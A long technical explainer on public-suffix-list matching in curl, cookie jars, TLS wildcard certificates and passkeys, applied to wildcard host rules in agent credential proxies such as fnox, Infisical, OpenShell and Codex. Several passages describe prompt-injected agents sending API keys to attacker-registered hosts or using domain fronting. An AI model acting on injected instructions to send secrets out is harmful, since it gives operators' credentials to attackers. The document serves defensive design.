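curl is a command-line tool and library that many applications use to send web requests. It can check cookie domains against the public suffix list, but only if whoever builds it includes a second library, libpsl. Between 2022 and 2026 its developers fixed four flaws in how it handled cookies for shared suffixes:

| Fixed | Server's host | Cookie domain | What went wrong | Fixed version |
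|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | `example.com.` | `com.` | The check without the list took any name with a dot to be safe | 7.83.1 |
| December 2023 | `curl.co.uk` | `co.UK` | The capitals got past the list check | 8.5.0 |
| June 2026 | `example.co.uk.` | `co.uk.` | The final dot got past the list check | 8.21.0 |
| September 2026 | `co.uk` | `co.uk` | curl kept a domain cookie where it should have kept a host-only one | 8.22.0 |

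The mixed-case flaw is the simplest. Domain names are case-insensitive, so co.UK and co.uk are the same name. curl's *CVE-2023-46218* (2023) explains that a server at curl.co.uk could set a cookie for co.UK, which curl would then send to unrelated sites. The public suffix list check treated the two spellings as different, but the rest of curl evidently treated them as the same, because otherwise it would not have sent the cookie. curl now converts both names to lower case before the check.

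The 2022 flaw affected only copies of curl built without the list. daniel.haxx.se's *A tale of a trailing dot* (2022), a post by curl's main developer, explains that many people leave the list out because of its size, especially on small embedded devices. Those copies instead used a crude test that treated any name containing a dot as not a top-level domain. This worked until version 7.82.0, when curl began keeping the trailing dot that a complete domain name can have. Axel Chong then noticed that `com.` contains a dot, so any site could set a cookie for all of .com by using that spelling.

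This fallback is close to the 1997 rule that a cookie's domain must have an inner dot, and it has the same flaw. Even after the fix, curl without the public suffix list accepts cookies for co.uk. curl's *CVE-2022-27779* (2022) advises users to upgrade or to build curl with libpsl.

Four years later, curl's *CVE-2026-8924* (2026) reported that a trailing dot still let a server at `example.co.uk.` set a cookie for `co.uk.`, even in copies of curl built with the public suffix list.

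Security teams disagreed about how serious the bug was. curl rated it low, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave it a critical score of 9.1 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-8924* scored it 6.5 because people seldom write host names with a final dot and the attacker can plant a cookie but not steal one. Neither reason would apply to a credential proxy with the same bug, because an attacker who has injected instructions into an agent can choose how the agent spells the host name, and a wrong match would send out the key.

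The September 2026 flaw does allow cookie theft. curl's *CVE-2026-82209* (2026) reports that curl did not apply the host-only exception for a server whose own name is a public suffix. If shops.example was on the list and set a login cookie for itself, curl would later send that cookie to any customer's shop it visited. An attacker couldn't cause this alone, because the company's server had to set the cookie first.

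The mixed-case flaw and both 2026 flaws date from version 7.46.0, the first to use the public suffix list. An ordinary test, in which example.co.uk tries to set a cookie for co.uk, would have missed all three. Tests for a host rule therefore need to include hostnames with capitals, hostnames with final dots, and hosts that are themselves public suffixes.

### An empty list that nobody noticed

Apache HttpClient, a Java library for web requests, had an error that did not depend on unusual spelling. Apache's *PSL (Public Suffix List) validation bypass* reports that version 5.4 disabled domain checks for cookies and for host name verification, which compares a server's name with its security certificate.

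Apache HttpComponents' *HttpComponents Project News* (2026) explains that the error occurred because the code that loads the public suffix list could no longer find the file. By default, the library therefore compared each domain with an empty list instead of one with thousands of entries. Version 5.4 came out on 23 September 2024, and version 5.4.3 fixed the error on 27 March 2025.

The same release had also improved the matching. In *Update PublicSuffixMatcher to use "formal algorithm*, Mass Dosage reported that HttpClient's matcher failed some of the Public Suffix List project's published tests, and contributed changes that made them all pass. Programs that relied on the default list didn't benefit, because the matcher had no entries to match against.

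Version 5.4.3 erred in the other direction, wrongly rejecting certificates for some private domains, according to Apache HttpClient's *Release 5.4.4*. Apache fixed that within about a month, whereas the empty list had lasted six months. Two cases prove little, but the difference is unsurprising, because a wrongly rejected certificate stops a connection and somebody complains.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-27820* rated the empty list as a moderate problem, partly because other security measures usually reduce the risk. A credential proxy may have no other measures, so if an operator writes too broad a wildcard rule, the list could be the only thing keeping the key from a stranger's host.

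### Libraries that start without a list

In the programming language Go, the cookie jar (2012) accepts a public suffix list as an option, and a jar created without options has no list. The documentation warns that this "is not secure", because the server for foo.co.uk can then set a cookie for bar.co.uk.

Without a public suffix list, Go's cookie jar groups cookies by the last two labels of the host name. In Go's tests, the expected group for both bbc.co.uk and www.bbc.co.uk is co.uk, which they would share with every other site under that suffix. The grouping does protect .com sites from each other. If foo.com sets a cookie for all of com, the jar stores it under foo.com and doesn't check that group when the program visits bar.com. Testing the jar only on .com sites would therefore not reveal the problem.

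Scrapy, a Python toolkit for collecting data from websites, didn't check cookie domains against a public suffix list. According to a security advisory on GitHub, example.co.uk could therefore set a cookie that Scrapy would send to any other site under co.uk. Versions 2.6.0 and 1.8.2 added the check. Users who couldn't upgrade could only turn cookies off or avoid sites under public suffixes that contain a dot.

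### Applications that work out the domain themselves

Some server software chooses a cookie's domain automatically, so one login works across all of a company's hosts. FusionAuth, a login product, chose the broadest domain that was not a top-level domain, according to a bug report on GitHub. For auth.example.com this gives example.com, as intended, but for auth.example.co.uk it gives co.uk.

A user called fin ran into this after setting up a FusionAuth server at auth.example.co.uk for a site at staging.example.co.uk. Logins had worked on the user's own computer, but on the real domain the server sent cookies with `Domain=co.uk` and the browser blocked them. The only harm was a broken login, because the browser had the public suffix list even though FusionAuth did not.

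One participant in the bug discussion suggested using only part of the list, such as the ICANN division or the entries under two-letter country domains. That would fix the co.uk case, but a server at auth.alice.github.io would still end up with github.io as its cookie domain.

A credential proxy has no browser to catch an overly broad rule, so if a setup tool turned auth.example.co.uk into the host rule `*.co.uk`, the proxy would enforce it. A tool that suggests rules should offer the exact host it started from and let the operator decide whether to widen the rule.

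### Preparing names for comparison

Most of these errors arose before the program reached any question of ownership. The interface between Go's cookie jar and its suffix list still has a developers' note asking which side should handle IP addresses, leading and trailing dots, letter case and non-English names. Go's suffix package (2012) has a similar note about case and dots. If each side leaves the work to the other, a name like `co.UK` can reach the list unchanged, as it did in curl. A credential proxy can avoid this by doing the preparation itself, in a fixed order:

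1. **Put the rule and the host into one canonical form.** Remove the port number and a single final dot, convert non-English names to their ASCII form, and change capitals to lower case. Go's jar does all this to the host of each request. The proxy should also reject names with empty labels, such as `example..com`. It should then use the resulting name for every later step, including the list lookup and the connection itself, so that it never checks one spelling and connects to another.
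2. **Set IP addresses aside.** An address should match only an identical address. Otherwise a rule such as `*.0.0.5` would cover both 10.0.0.5 and 203.0.0.5, two unrelated machines. Go's jar also treats anything containing a colon or a percent sign as an address. This prevents it from reading `::1%.www.example.com`, which begins with the address a computer uses for itself, as a host under www.example.com.
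3. **Compare whole labels from the right.** Once the proxy has split badacme.com and acme.com at the dots, it compares "badacme" with "acme" and finds them different. There is no leading dot for a programmer to forget. Starting from the right also rejects acme.com.attacker.net at the first label.
4. **Refuse wildcard rules if the list is missing.** Exact rules don't need the list and can keep working. Go's jar does something similar when a list gives an impossible answer: it files the cookie under the exact host name.

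The last step needs to check more than whether the file opened, because lookups in an empty list still return plausible answers. Under the default rule, for example, the proxy would take uk as the public suffix of example.co.uk. To catch this, the proxy can look up co.uk and github.io at startup, one from each division of the list, and turn wildcard rules off unless both are identified as public suffixes.

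## Wildcard certificates and passkeys: two systems that already check suffixes

An encrypted website proves its identity with a certificate, which can contain a name such as `*.example.com`, written exactly like a wildcard host rule. A passkey, which replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys, can work on all of a company's hosts, much as a domain cookie does. Both systems use the public suffix list to stop a name from covering hosts that belong to somebody else. But they check the list at different times and use different parts of it, so a developer who wants to copy one of them for a credential proxy needs to know why they differ.

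### What the asterisk covers in a certificate

When a program opens an HTTPS connection, the server presents a certificate listing the host names it may use. The program compares those names with the host it meant to reach, and should end the connection if none matches. A certification authority, an organisation that browser makers trust, has already checked the names and signed the certificate.

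*Service Identity in TLS* (Saint-Andre and Salz, 2023), published as the standard RFC 9525, sets out how a program compares the name in a certificate with the name it expects (TLS is the encryption protocol behind HTTPS). The program compares the two names label by label, ignoring case. A name in the certificate may contain one asterisk, which must be the whole of the leftmost label and matches exactly one label. The program must ignore names that break these rules, such as `*.*.example.com` or `api*.example.com`.

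| Host | Does a certificate for `*.example.com` cover it? | Does a domain cookie for example.com reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| example.com | No | Yes |
| api.example.com | Yes | Yes |
| v2.api.example.com | No | Yes |

Limiting a wildcard to one label would give API keys some protection. The rule `*.amazonaws.com` would no longer cover an attacker's host at abc.execute-api.eu-central-1.amazonaws.com, which has three labels in front of the base. But it wouldn't cover Amazon's own sqs.eu-west-1.amazonaws.com either, and `*.github.io` would still cover attacker.github.io. The limit reduces the number of hosts that a careless rule exposes, but like the early cookie rules, it doesn't distinguish between hosts by owner.

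RFC 9525 warns that a wildcard certificate can vouch for "rogue or buggy hosts" within its domain, but it leaves wildcards for public suffixes, such as `*.co.uk`, out of scope. A program that follows only RFC 9525 will therefore accept a certificate for `*.co.uk`, so it is up to certificate authorities not to issue one.

### What an authority must refuse

Certification authorities and browser makers agree on rules for certificates in a voluntary body, the CA/Browser Forum. Its *Ballot 96* (2013) introduced a check on wildcards shortly before ICANN began adding hundreds of new top-level domains. The check now appears in the Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026).

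Before issuing a wildcard certificate, a certificate authority must determine whether the part after the asterisk is "registry-controlled" or a public suffix. If it is, the authority must refuse unless the applicant proves rightful control of every name under it. An authority may issue `*.example.com` to Example Co., but must not issue `*.co.uk`. Anyone with a certificate for `*.co.uk` could impersonate example.co.uk and every other site directly under the suffix.

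The Forum acknowledges that the DNS does not show which names a registry controls. It calls checking a public suffix list current best practice and tells certificate authorities to fetch a fresh copy regularly. A 2014 ballot added that an authority using the list should consult only its ICANN division, which the 2026 text still recommends (CA/Browser Forum, 2014). The ballot also deleted a sentence that would have given preference to an IETF procedure if one ever appeared.

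So certificate authorities must have a procedure, but they don't have to use the public suffix list. *Final Minutes of the 2025-08-07 CA/B Forum Validation Subcommittee Teleconference* (Bonnell, 2025) records a discussion of whether to require its use. The Forum had rejected the idea before, partly on the advice of Ryan Sleevi, who helped maintain the list. The members also noted that nobody had defined "registry-controlled" or decided what proves control of a whole namespace.

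One participant asked whether an authority could issue `*.com` to Verisign, the company that runs the com registry. Ben Wilson of Mozilla replied that the wording might allow it. The exception was probably meant for top-level domains such as .toyota, where one company controls every name, but the text does not limit it to those. A year later, the August 2026 text still let an applicant show control "in an appropriate way" without defining what counts as appropriate.

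### Proving control of a domain

Even for an ordinary name such as `*.example.com`, the authority needs evidence that the applicant controls the domain. The applicant might provide it by putting a file on a website or a record in the DNS. These prove different things, because someone who can edit one website may not control the domain's other hosts.

A contributor to a Mozilla mailing list (2017) described how this could go wrong. A company pays a cheap hosting firm to run a brochure site at www.example.com. A dishonest employee there puts the required file on the site and obtains a certificate for `*.example.com`. The employee can then impersonate the company's mail servers and APIs, which the hosting firm never ran. The contributor considered a DNS record the most suitable proof for a wildcard.

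The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC0101v2* (2026) brought the rules on which methods suit wildcards together in one table. It also closed a loophole involving aliases, DNS records that point one name to another. Suppose example.com is an alias for example.org, which belongs to a content delivery company. Under one reading of the old rules, an authority could handle a request for blog.example.com like this:

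1. Remove "blog", leaving example.com.
2. Follow the alias from example.com to example.org.
3. Accept proof that the applicant controls example.org.

The content delivery company could then have obtained a certificate for blog.example.com, or any other subdomain of example.com, without controlling it. Certificate authorities must now follow aliases before removing labels. The 27 authorities and four browser makers that voted all supported the change, and authorities had until 15 November 2026 to comply.

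Credential proxies can avoid a similar mistake by ignoring DNS aliases when they match host rules. If `api.example.com` is an alias for a rented cloud server, the proxy should compare the rule with `api.example.com`, the name in the request. Saint-Andre and Salz likewise forbid programs from treating the intermediate names in a DNS lookup as the expected name, unless the application can authenticate them.

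### Why GitHub can hold a certificate for github.io

The Forum gives no reason for leaving out the private division, but a good reason is that it lets GitHub offer HTTPS on every user's site with one certificate for `*.github.io`. GitHub registered github.io, controls its DNS and runs the servers for all the sites under it, so it can keep the certificate's private key on its own servers. Alice can't get the same certificate, because controlling the files at alice.github.io does not give her control of github.io.

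If certificate authorities applied the private division too, GitHub would have to either prove control of the whole namespace under a poorly defined exception or obtain a separate certificate for each site. This would protect nobody, since GitHub already controls where every name under github.io resolves. A certificate for `*.co.uk` has no comparable legitimate use, because the companies under co.uk run their own servers with their own certificates.

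A private suffix is both a public suffix and a registered domain, and standards writers have struggled with these two roles. van Kesteren (2018) relayed a question about appspot.com, where Google hosts customers' applications. It is listed as a public suffix, but Google also registered it under com like any other customer. In the same discussion, West (2018) asked whether Google was in effect the registrar for appspot.com, and GitHub for github.io. For certificates, it makes sense to treat GitHub as the owner of github.io, because GitHub is the party requesting the certificate.

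A credential proxy gets its host rules from an operator who hasn't proved control of github.io and normally doesn't have it. If the proxy ignored the private division of the public suffix list, as a certificate authority does, it would accept `*.github.io` without the proof of control that makes the wildcard safe for certificates.

Checking the server's certificate doesn't prevent an injected agent from sending a key to an attacker's site. If the agent sends a request to attacker.github.io, GitHub's wildcard certificate is valid for that host and the connection succeeds. The certificate confirms only that the proxy reached attacker.github.io, the host the attacker chose to receive the key.

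### Where a passkey works

A passkey consists of a private key, which the user's device or password manager keeps, and a public key, which the website stores. At login, the website sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature. W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard for passkeys, calls the website the relying party and allows only sites belonging to that party to use the passkey. Level 3, the latest version, became a W3C Recommendation in 2026.

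The website chooses a domain name as its relying-party identifier, which sets the passkey's scope. According to PPC Land's *webauthn level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*, the identifier must equal the site's effective domain, normally its host name, or be a registrable domain suffix of it. A site at login.example.com can choose login.example.com or example.com, but not com or example.org. If it chooses example.com, the user can also use the passkey at shop.example.com.

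Curity's login software uses the exact host name by default and lets an administrator choose a wider identifier. The same approach would suit a proxy's setup tool.

Some companies have sites under several registrable domains, such as example.com, example.co.uk and example.sg, which no shared suffix can cover. The new standard lets such a company publish a file at a fixed address on the identifier's domain, listing the other web addresses that may use the passkey. This list resembles the list of hosts that Marc Solomon suggested for cookies in 1996, and a set of exact host rules for an API key.

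### The registrable-suffix test

The "registrable domain suffix" test comes from the HTML Standard, maintained by WHATWG, a standards group led by browser makers. It originally served `document.domain`, a feature that lets pages on different hosts of a domain read each other's content. Browser makers are now removing that feature because it weakens security. When Firefox's developers planned to reuse the test for passkeys, one of them asked on Mozilla's bug tracker why any new standard would rely on "the horrible .domain feature". The answer was that passkeys needed only the feature's public suffix logic.

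The test compares a proposed suffix with the site's host. In slightly condensed form, it runs as follows:

1. If the proposed suffix is empty or is not a valid host, reject it.
2. If it equals the host, accept it.
3. If either one is an IP address, reject it.
4. If the host does not end with a dot followed by the proposed suffix, reject it.
5. If the proposed suffix is itself a public suffix, reject it.
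6. If the host's public suffix ends with a dot followed by the proposed suffix, reject it.
7. Otherwise, accept it.

Steps 2 to 4 perform largely the same check as domain-match for cookies. Step 5 prevents example.com from claiming com. The reason for step 6 is harder to see, but the standard's examples with amazonaws.com make it clearer. In those examples, the list contains `*.compute.amazonaws.com` but has no entry for amazonaws.com itself.

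| Proposed suffix | Host | Host's public suffix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| amazonaws.com | test.amazonaws.com | com | Accepted |
| amazonaws.com | www.example.compute.amazonaws.com | example.compute.amazonaws.com | Rejected at step 6 |
| compute.amazonaws.com | example.compute.amazonaws.com | example.compute.amazonaws.com | Rejected at step 6 |
| example.compute.amazonaws.com | www.example.compute.amazonaws.com | example.compute.amazonaws.com | Rejected at step 5 |

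The proposed suffix is amazonaws.com in both of the first two rows, but the results differ. No entry on the list separates test.amazonaws.com from amazonaws.com, so the test treats both names as belonging to one party. The host in the second row is under a public suffix longer than amazonaws.com. Accepting amazonaws.com there would let a customer's server claim a name that covers Amazon and its other customers.

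The third row shows that checking only the proposed suffix is not enough. On a strict reading of the wildcard entry, compute.amazonaws.com, like elb.amazonaws.com, is not a public suffix, so it passes step 5. Step 6 rejects it because that step also checks the host.

When the two names differ, steps 5 and 6 together require them to have the same registrable domain. A host rule can use the same test, with the wildcard base as the proposed suffix and the request's destination as the host. A rule for `*.amazonaws.com` would then release a key to test.amazonaws.com but not to a customer's server at www.example.compute.amazonaws.com. The test still depends on the list, so it would pass an API Gateway host in a region that Amazon had not yet submitted.

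The standard parses the proposed suffix as a host before comparing it, so `0x10203` matches the address 0.1.2.3, which is the same number written differently. It also treats `example.com` and `example.com.` as different names and rejects the pair, so a proxy that reuses the test should remove final dots first.

### Checking once or on every use

| | Wildcard certificate | Passkey |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the suffix | The certification authority | The browser |
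| When | Before issuing the certificate | Whenever a site creates or uses a passkey |
| Part of the list | ICANN division only, by recommendation | Both divisions |
| Can the owner of a suffix cover all the names under it? | Yes, with proof of control | No |

Most programs use both divisions of the public suffix list, according to Mozilla's wiki. The passkey test must use both because the website proposing the identifier may belong to a customer on a shared parent domain. For example, a customer's site at alice.github.io must not be able to request a passkey for all of github.io. GitHub can still have a passkey for a site at github.io itself, because step 2 accepts an identical name before the test consults the list.

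A check made only when an authority issues a certificate can go out of date, but certificates expire. The Baseline Requirements have limited new certificates to 200 days since March 2026, and the limit will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. A host rule may have no expiry date. If a proxy checked `*.shops.example` only when the operator saved it, the rule could still be in force years after the company decided to sell subdomains.

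A proxy therefore has more reason than a certificate authority to check on every use. Checking when the operator saves the rule is still useful, because the operator can fix a refused wildcard immediately instead of discovering the problem when an agent's request fails.

Some browsers check certificate wildcards themselves instead of relying entirely on certificate authorities. On Mozilla's bug tracker, a contributor wanted Mozilla's security library to reject wildcards for public suffixes. A developer signing as Gerv replied that the library should not use the public suffix list to reject certificates from a trusted authority. The contributor answered that even a rightful holder of a `*.co.uk` certificate could impersonate every site under that suffix, and that Chrome already required at least one label between the asterisk and a registry-controlled suffix.

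Gerv's argument assumes that a certificate authority has properly vetted the certificate before the browser sees it. No comparable organisation reviews an operator's host rules, so the proxy's own check may be the only one.

A mistake also does more harm with an API key than with a passkey. A website that wrongly receives a passkey's signature can't sign the next challenge because it doesn't have the private key, whereas a server that wrongly receives an API key can usually keep using it until somebody notices and revokes it.

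Developers can reuse existing code to check suffixes outside the browser. A passkey client documented on Docs.rs, which hosts documentation for Rust libraries, takes a public suffix provider as a separate component and uses it to check where requests come from. A proxy built the same way could update its suffix list without changing its matching code.

### Password managers

Password managers often match saved logins by registrable domain. Bitwarden has long done this by default, under the name "base domain". A password saved at login.example.com is then also available at shop.example.com, which is convenient when a company moves its login page. Users who want a narrower match can choose to compare the full host name.

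A proxy shouldn't copy that default. If an operator stored a key for api.example.com, base-domain matching would let the proxy send it to any host under example.com, even though the operator never wrote a wildcard. A takeover of any of those subdomains could then expose the key.

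## Wildcard rules in fnox, Infisical and NVIDIA OpenShell

Credential proxies for agents mostly avoid the broad default that password managers use. An operator who writes `api.example.com` gets only that host and has to add an asterisk to get more. The products differ in what the asterisk covers and which wildcards they reject as too broad.

fnox is an open-source tool for managing secrets, Infisical is a company that sells secret storage, and OpenShell is NVIDIA's sandbox for running agents. fnox and OpenShell both refuse `*.com`. None of the three documents a check that would refuse `*.co.uk` or `*.github.io`.

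### What the asterisk covers

According to fnox's manual page, *Credential proxy*, each rule ties one secret to one domain and specifies the header or query parameter that carries the secret. A rule can also limit the request's method and path. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the secret only if all of these match. The domain can begin with an asterisk, which stands for exactly one label, so `*.s3.example.com` covers `bucket.s3.example.com` but not `s3.example.com` or `a.b.s3.example.com`. The asterisk can't appear anywhere else, and at least two labels must follow it, so fnox refuses `api.*` and `*.com`.

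Beyond that, operators have only the manual's advice to use wildcards for domains they control or fully trust. The advice is sound, but operators can follow it only if they know who else can get a subdomain of those domains.

An older copy of fnox's *Credential proxy* states that domains are exact and "there are no wildcards". According to Releasebot's *fnox Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 1.43.0 added wildcards on 26 October 2026, in the same change that let a rule put a secret in the query string. The older copy allows secrets only in headers, so it must predate that release. The notes for the eight releases since then, up to version 1.51.0, mention no change to how wildcards match.

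The asterisk works the same way in Infisical's Agent Proxy, where `*.github.com` covers api.github.com but not a.b.github.com or github.com itself. Infisical has deprecated Agent Proxy in favour of a newer product, Agent Vault. Existing setups still work, but operators have to recreate them in Agent Vault before a future release removes them. They should then retest every wildcard, because the same pattern can match different hosts in different products.

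OpenShell accepts more kinds of wildcard. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* allows one or two asterisks as the first label, as in `*.example.com` and `**.example.com`. An asterisk can also stand for part of the first label, as in `*-aiplatform.googleapis.com`. OpenShell refuses a bare `*` or `**`, a wildcard for a whole top-level domain such as `*.com`, and an asterisk in any later label. It checks for these when it loads a policy, so the operator learns of a bad rule before an agent can use it.

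### Four rules that a validator should refuse

Strangers can get names under com, co.uk, github.io and amazonaws.com, so a proxy should not send a key to every host under any of them. OpenAI's Codex coding agent is a useful comparison because its matching code is public. Its network proxy decides which hosts the agent can reach, not which hosts receive a secret, but it has to compare names in the same way.

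| Product | `*.com` | `*.co.uk` | `*.github.io` | `*.amazonaws.com` | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fnox | refused | probably accepted | probably accepted | probably accepted | Manual for `*.com`; the rest inferred from the two-label minimum |
| Infisical | probably accepted | probably accepted | probably accepted | probably accepted | Inferred, because the documentation gives no minimum |
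| OpenShell | refused | probably accepted | probably accepted | probably accepted | Reference page for `*.com`; the rest inferred, because the refusal covers only top-level domains |
| Codex | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted | An early version of the matching code |

A two-label minimum repeats the 1997 cookie rule, which blocked cookies scoped to .com but allowed them for .co.uk. It is weaker than Netscape's rule, which required an extra dot under country domains. A higher minimum would not help. If fnox required three labels after the asterisk, it would refuse `*.example.com` as well as `*.co.uk`, and it would still accept `*.execute-api.eu-central-1.amazonaws.com`.

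Counting labels is still worthwhile because it's a simple way to catch the worst mistakes and restricts operators very little. For example, a company that uses .corp for its internal machines can't write `*.corp` in fnox, but it can write `*.payments.corp`.

fnox checks destinations carefully in other ways. Since version 1.43.0, fnox has looked up every address a host name leads to, refused private and internal addresses unless the operator allows them, and connected only to addresses it has checked. An attacker with a name under the operator's wildcard therefore can't point that name at a machine inside the operator's network. But the attacker can still point it at their own server on the public internet, and that is enough to steal a key.

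Codex avoids several mistakes found in cookie libraries. It removes port numbers and final dots and converts names to lower case. It then turns `*.example.com` into a pattern that requires at least one character and a dot before example.com, so badexample.com does not match.

However, the early version also passes any entry it doesn't recognise as a wildcard to a general pattern-matching library, which treats every asterisk as special. If an operator wrote `api*`, the entry would match api.attacker.net. A safer validator would accept only the forms listed in its documentation.

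### One label or any depth

The same wildcard characters have different meanings in other products. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, the manual page for the cloud company's agent sandboxes, describes wildcards that match any number of labels. nono, a command-line sandbox, keeps wildcards for network access separate from secrets. *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (Loganathan, 2026) describes a proxy that adds headers based on a request's host and path.

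| Product | What `*.example.com` covers | Other forms | Does the host entry decide where a secret goes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Names at any depth | `**.example.com` also covers example.com | No, only network access |
| nono | Names under example.com | Named groups of hosts | No, each secret has one fixed address |
| Docker | One label | `**.example.com` covers any number of labels | Yes |
| Vercel | Names at any depth | An asterisk can replace any whole label; a bare `*` covers every host | Yes |
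| LangSmith | Published examples use exact hosts | `/repos/*` in paths | Yes |

None of these products has a documented check against the public suffix list, and neither the matching code in Codex nor the policy code in nono contains such a check.

The pattern `*.example.com` matches one subdomain label in Docker but subdomains of any depth in Vercel, so an operator who moves it unchanged from Docker to Vercel allows more hosts. Vercel also accepts an asterisk in the middle of a name, and its documentation gives the example `www.*.com`, which matches www.example.com. That pattern would also match www.attacker.com, and anybody can register a .com domain, so a credential allowlist should never use this form.

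As with certificates, a one-label limit restricts how deep a wildcard reaches, but not who owns the names it covers. It can lead an operator to write a worse rule. Suppose a company's API is at abc.execute-api.eu-central-1.amazonaws.com and the operator tries `*.amazonaws.com` in fnox. The rule doesn't match, so the operator lengthens it to `*.execute-api.eu-central-1.amazonaws.com`, which does. But Amazon gives each customer's API one label directly under that name, so the new rule covers only customers' APIs, whereas the first would have covered mostly Amazon's own servers.

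The example in fnox's manual follows the same pattern, sending a secret called `S3_TOKEN` to `*.s3.example.com`. This is safe if one company owns every bucket there. An operator who adapts it to Amazon by writing `*.s3.amazonaws.com` gets a rule that also covers other customers' buckets. Blaxel, another company that runs agent sandboxes, uses `*.s3.amazonaws.com` as its example of a wildcard in a network allowlist.

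In Vercel, a wildcard also weakens a defence against domain fronting. An HTTPS request contains the host name twice, first unencrypted when the connection starts and then encrypted in the `Host` header. Vercel's firewall matches its rules against the unencrypted name, but servers shared by many sites may use the `Host` header to choose a site. An injected agent could therefore put an approved host in the unencrypted name and the attacker's site in the `Host` header.

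Many providers reject such a mismatch, but Vercel does not block it by default. It suggests a rule that overwrites the `Host` header with the approved name. This works for `api.example.com`, but a rule for `*.example.com` has no single name to use, so the operator would still need a separate rule for each host.

### Asterisks inside a label

OpenShell's partial wildcards suit services that include a region in the first label of their hostnames. NVIDIA's *Google Vertex AI*, a guide to using Google's AI platform from OpenShell, gives the platform's regional hostnames as `<region>-aiplatform.googleapis.com`, such as `us-central1-aiplatform.googleapis.com`. The rule `*-aiplatform.googleapis.com` covers all these hosts and is much narrower than `*.googleapis.com`.

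The wildcard doesn't cover the whole service. The global host, `aiplatform.googleapis.com`, has no hyphen before "aiplatform". The hosts for the United States as a whole and the European Union as a whole have the form `aiplatform.<region>.rep.googleapis.com`, which puts the region in the second label, where OpenShell does not accept an asterisk. An operator who needs all three hosts has to list each one by its exact name.

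The Google rule is reasonably safe because Google chooses the names. On a domain where customers choose their own, a partial wildcard only matches the spelling of a name, without checking who controls it. Suppose a company called Acme has two APIs on Microsoft's cloud, at acme-orders.azure-api.net and acme-billing.azure-api.net, and covers both with `acme-*.azure-api.net`. Any Microsoft customer can claim an unused name under azure-api.net, so an attacker can take acme-support.azure-api.net and receive Acme's key if a prompt-injected agent sends it there.

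Vercel doesn't support partial wildcards, and programs that follow the current standard ignore them in certificates. For Acme, two exact names would be quicker to check and would leave no other matching name for the attacker to register.

### When several rules match

A proxy with more than one rule sometimes has to choose which secret a request should carry. Infisical has a fixed order. Its host patterns can include a port and a path, and Agent Proxy picks among those that match a request as follows:

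1. An exact host beats a wildcard.
2. A pattern with a specific port beats one that allows any port.
3. The pattern with the longest matching path wins.
4. If there is still a tie, the service whose name comes first in the alphabet wins.

If a wildcard covers exactly one label, a host can match only one wildcard pattern, the one formed by replacing the host's first label with `*`. With wildcards that match at any depth, v2.api.example.com matches both `*.example.com` and `*.api.example.com`, so the proxy needs another rule to choose between them.

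Suppose an operator has three Infisical services, each with its own key. `general` covers `*.example.com`, `orders` covers `api.example.com/v1`, and `reports` covers `api.example.com/v1/reports`. Under Infisical's order, requests get these keys:

| Request | Key sent |
|---|---|
| api.example.com/v1/reports/7 | `reports` |
| api.example.com/v1/orders | `orders` |
| api.example.com/v2/orders | `general` |
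| uploads.example.com/v1 | `general` |
| a.b.example.com/v1 | none |

Adding a narrow rule for a host does not remove that host from a broader rule. Neither of the exact rules for api.example.com covers `/v2/orders`, so a request to that path matches the wildcard and gets the general key, even though an operator might expect only the exact rules to apply to that host.

The alphabetical tie-break can also cause surprises. If `billing` and `general` both cover `*.example.com`, requests get the billing key. Renaming `billing` to `payments` would switch them to the general key, even though no host or secret has changed.

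Infisical describes its host patterns as "for routing only", because the folder that holds a service determines which agents can use it. But routing also determines which key goes to which host, so an operator should choose these patterns as carefully as any other host rule.

Codex takes a simpler approach to network access, where a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. This lets an operator allow `*.example.com` and then exclude one host. Deny rules can't make a wildcard on a shared domain safe, because the operator would have to deny every name an attacker might register.

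Rules meant to deny everything are easy to get wrong. In March 2026 Codex stopped accepting a bare `*`, which OpenAI had introduced for testing, but *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026), a third-party guide from June, still describes it as valid. The guide's example allows `**.npmjs.org` and denies `*`, apparently to block everything else. If deny rules always take precedence, as the guide also states, this configuration blocks npmjs.org too. This error is easy to notice because nothing works, whereas an equally wrong allow rule may go unnoticed until somebody uses it.

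### Whether each secret has its own hosts

By default, a single entry in fnox sets both which hosts are reachable and which can receive a secret, so a narrow network allowlist can't make up for a broad host rule. In strict mode, fnox blocks every host without a rule, except those on a separate list of hosts that never receive secrets. A rule for `*.azure-api.net` therefore both allows connections to an attacker's host under that domain and releases the key to it.

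An NVIDIA OpenShell policy instead lists the endpoints that a sandbox can reach and the programs that may connect to each one. When the proxy inspects a request, it can replace a placeholder with the real value if the sandbox's configured credentials include the placeholder's name. For each endpoint, the operator can turn on policy settings that extend this replacement to request bodies and to messages on long-lived connections. But the policy format has no field that ties a particular credential to a particular host.

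Suppose a policy allows `api.github.com` and `*.example.com`, and the sandbox has placeholders for both services' credentials. A prompt-injected agent could send the GitHub placeholder to `attacker.example.com`. The policy format does not distinguish this from a legitimate request with the Example key. OpenShell configures credentials separately, through "providers", and a limit there could still prevent the GitHub token from being sent. Without such a limit, every secret in the sandbox can be sent to any host the broadest network rule allows.

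The list of permitted programs helps somewhat. If only GitHub's command-line tool can reach api.github.com and only another program can reach `*.example.com`, a single compromised program can't contact both. But a prompt-injected agent that can run both programs can use whichever one suits the attacker.

nono has the safest arrangement of these products. Its policy can allow a whole family of hosts, such as everything ending in .googleapis.com, and its code turns that into a wildcard without checking who owns the names. But each credential has its own route with one upstream address. The wildcard opens the network and never carries a key, so a mistake in it can let data out without also giving away the secret.

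Docker's built-in services show that exact host lists can work for large providers too. The GitHub service sends its token to six named hosts, including api.github.com, gist.github.com and raw.githubusercontent.com. When GitHub adds a host, Docker has to update the list, and until then requests to the new host go without the token.

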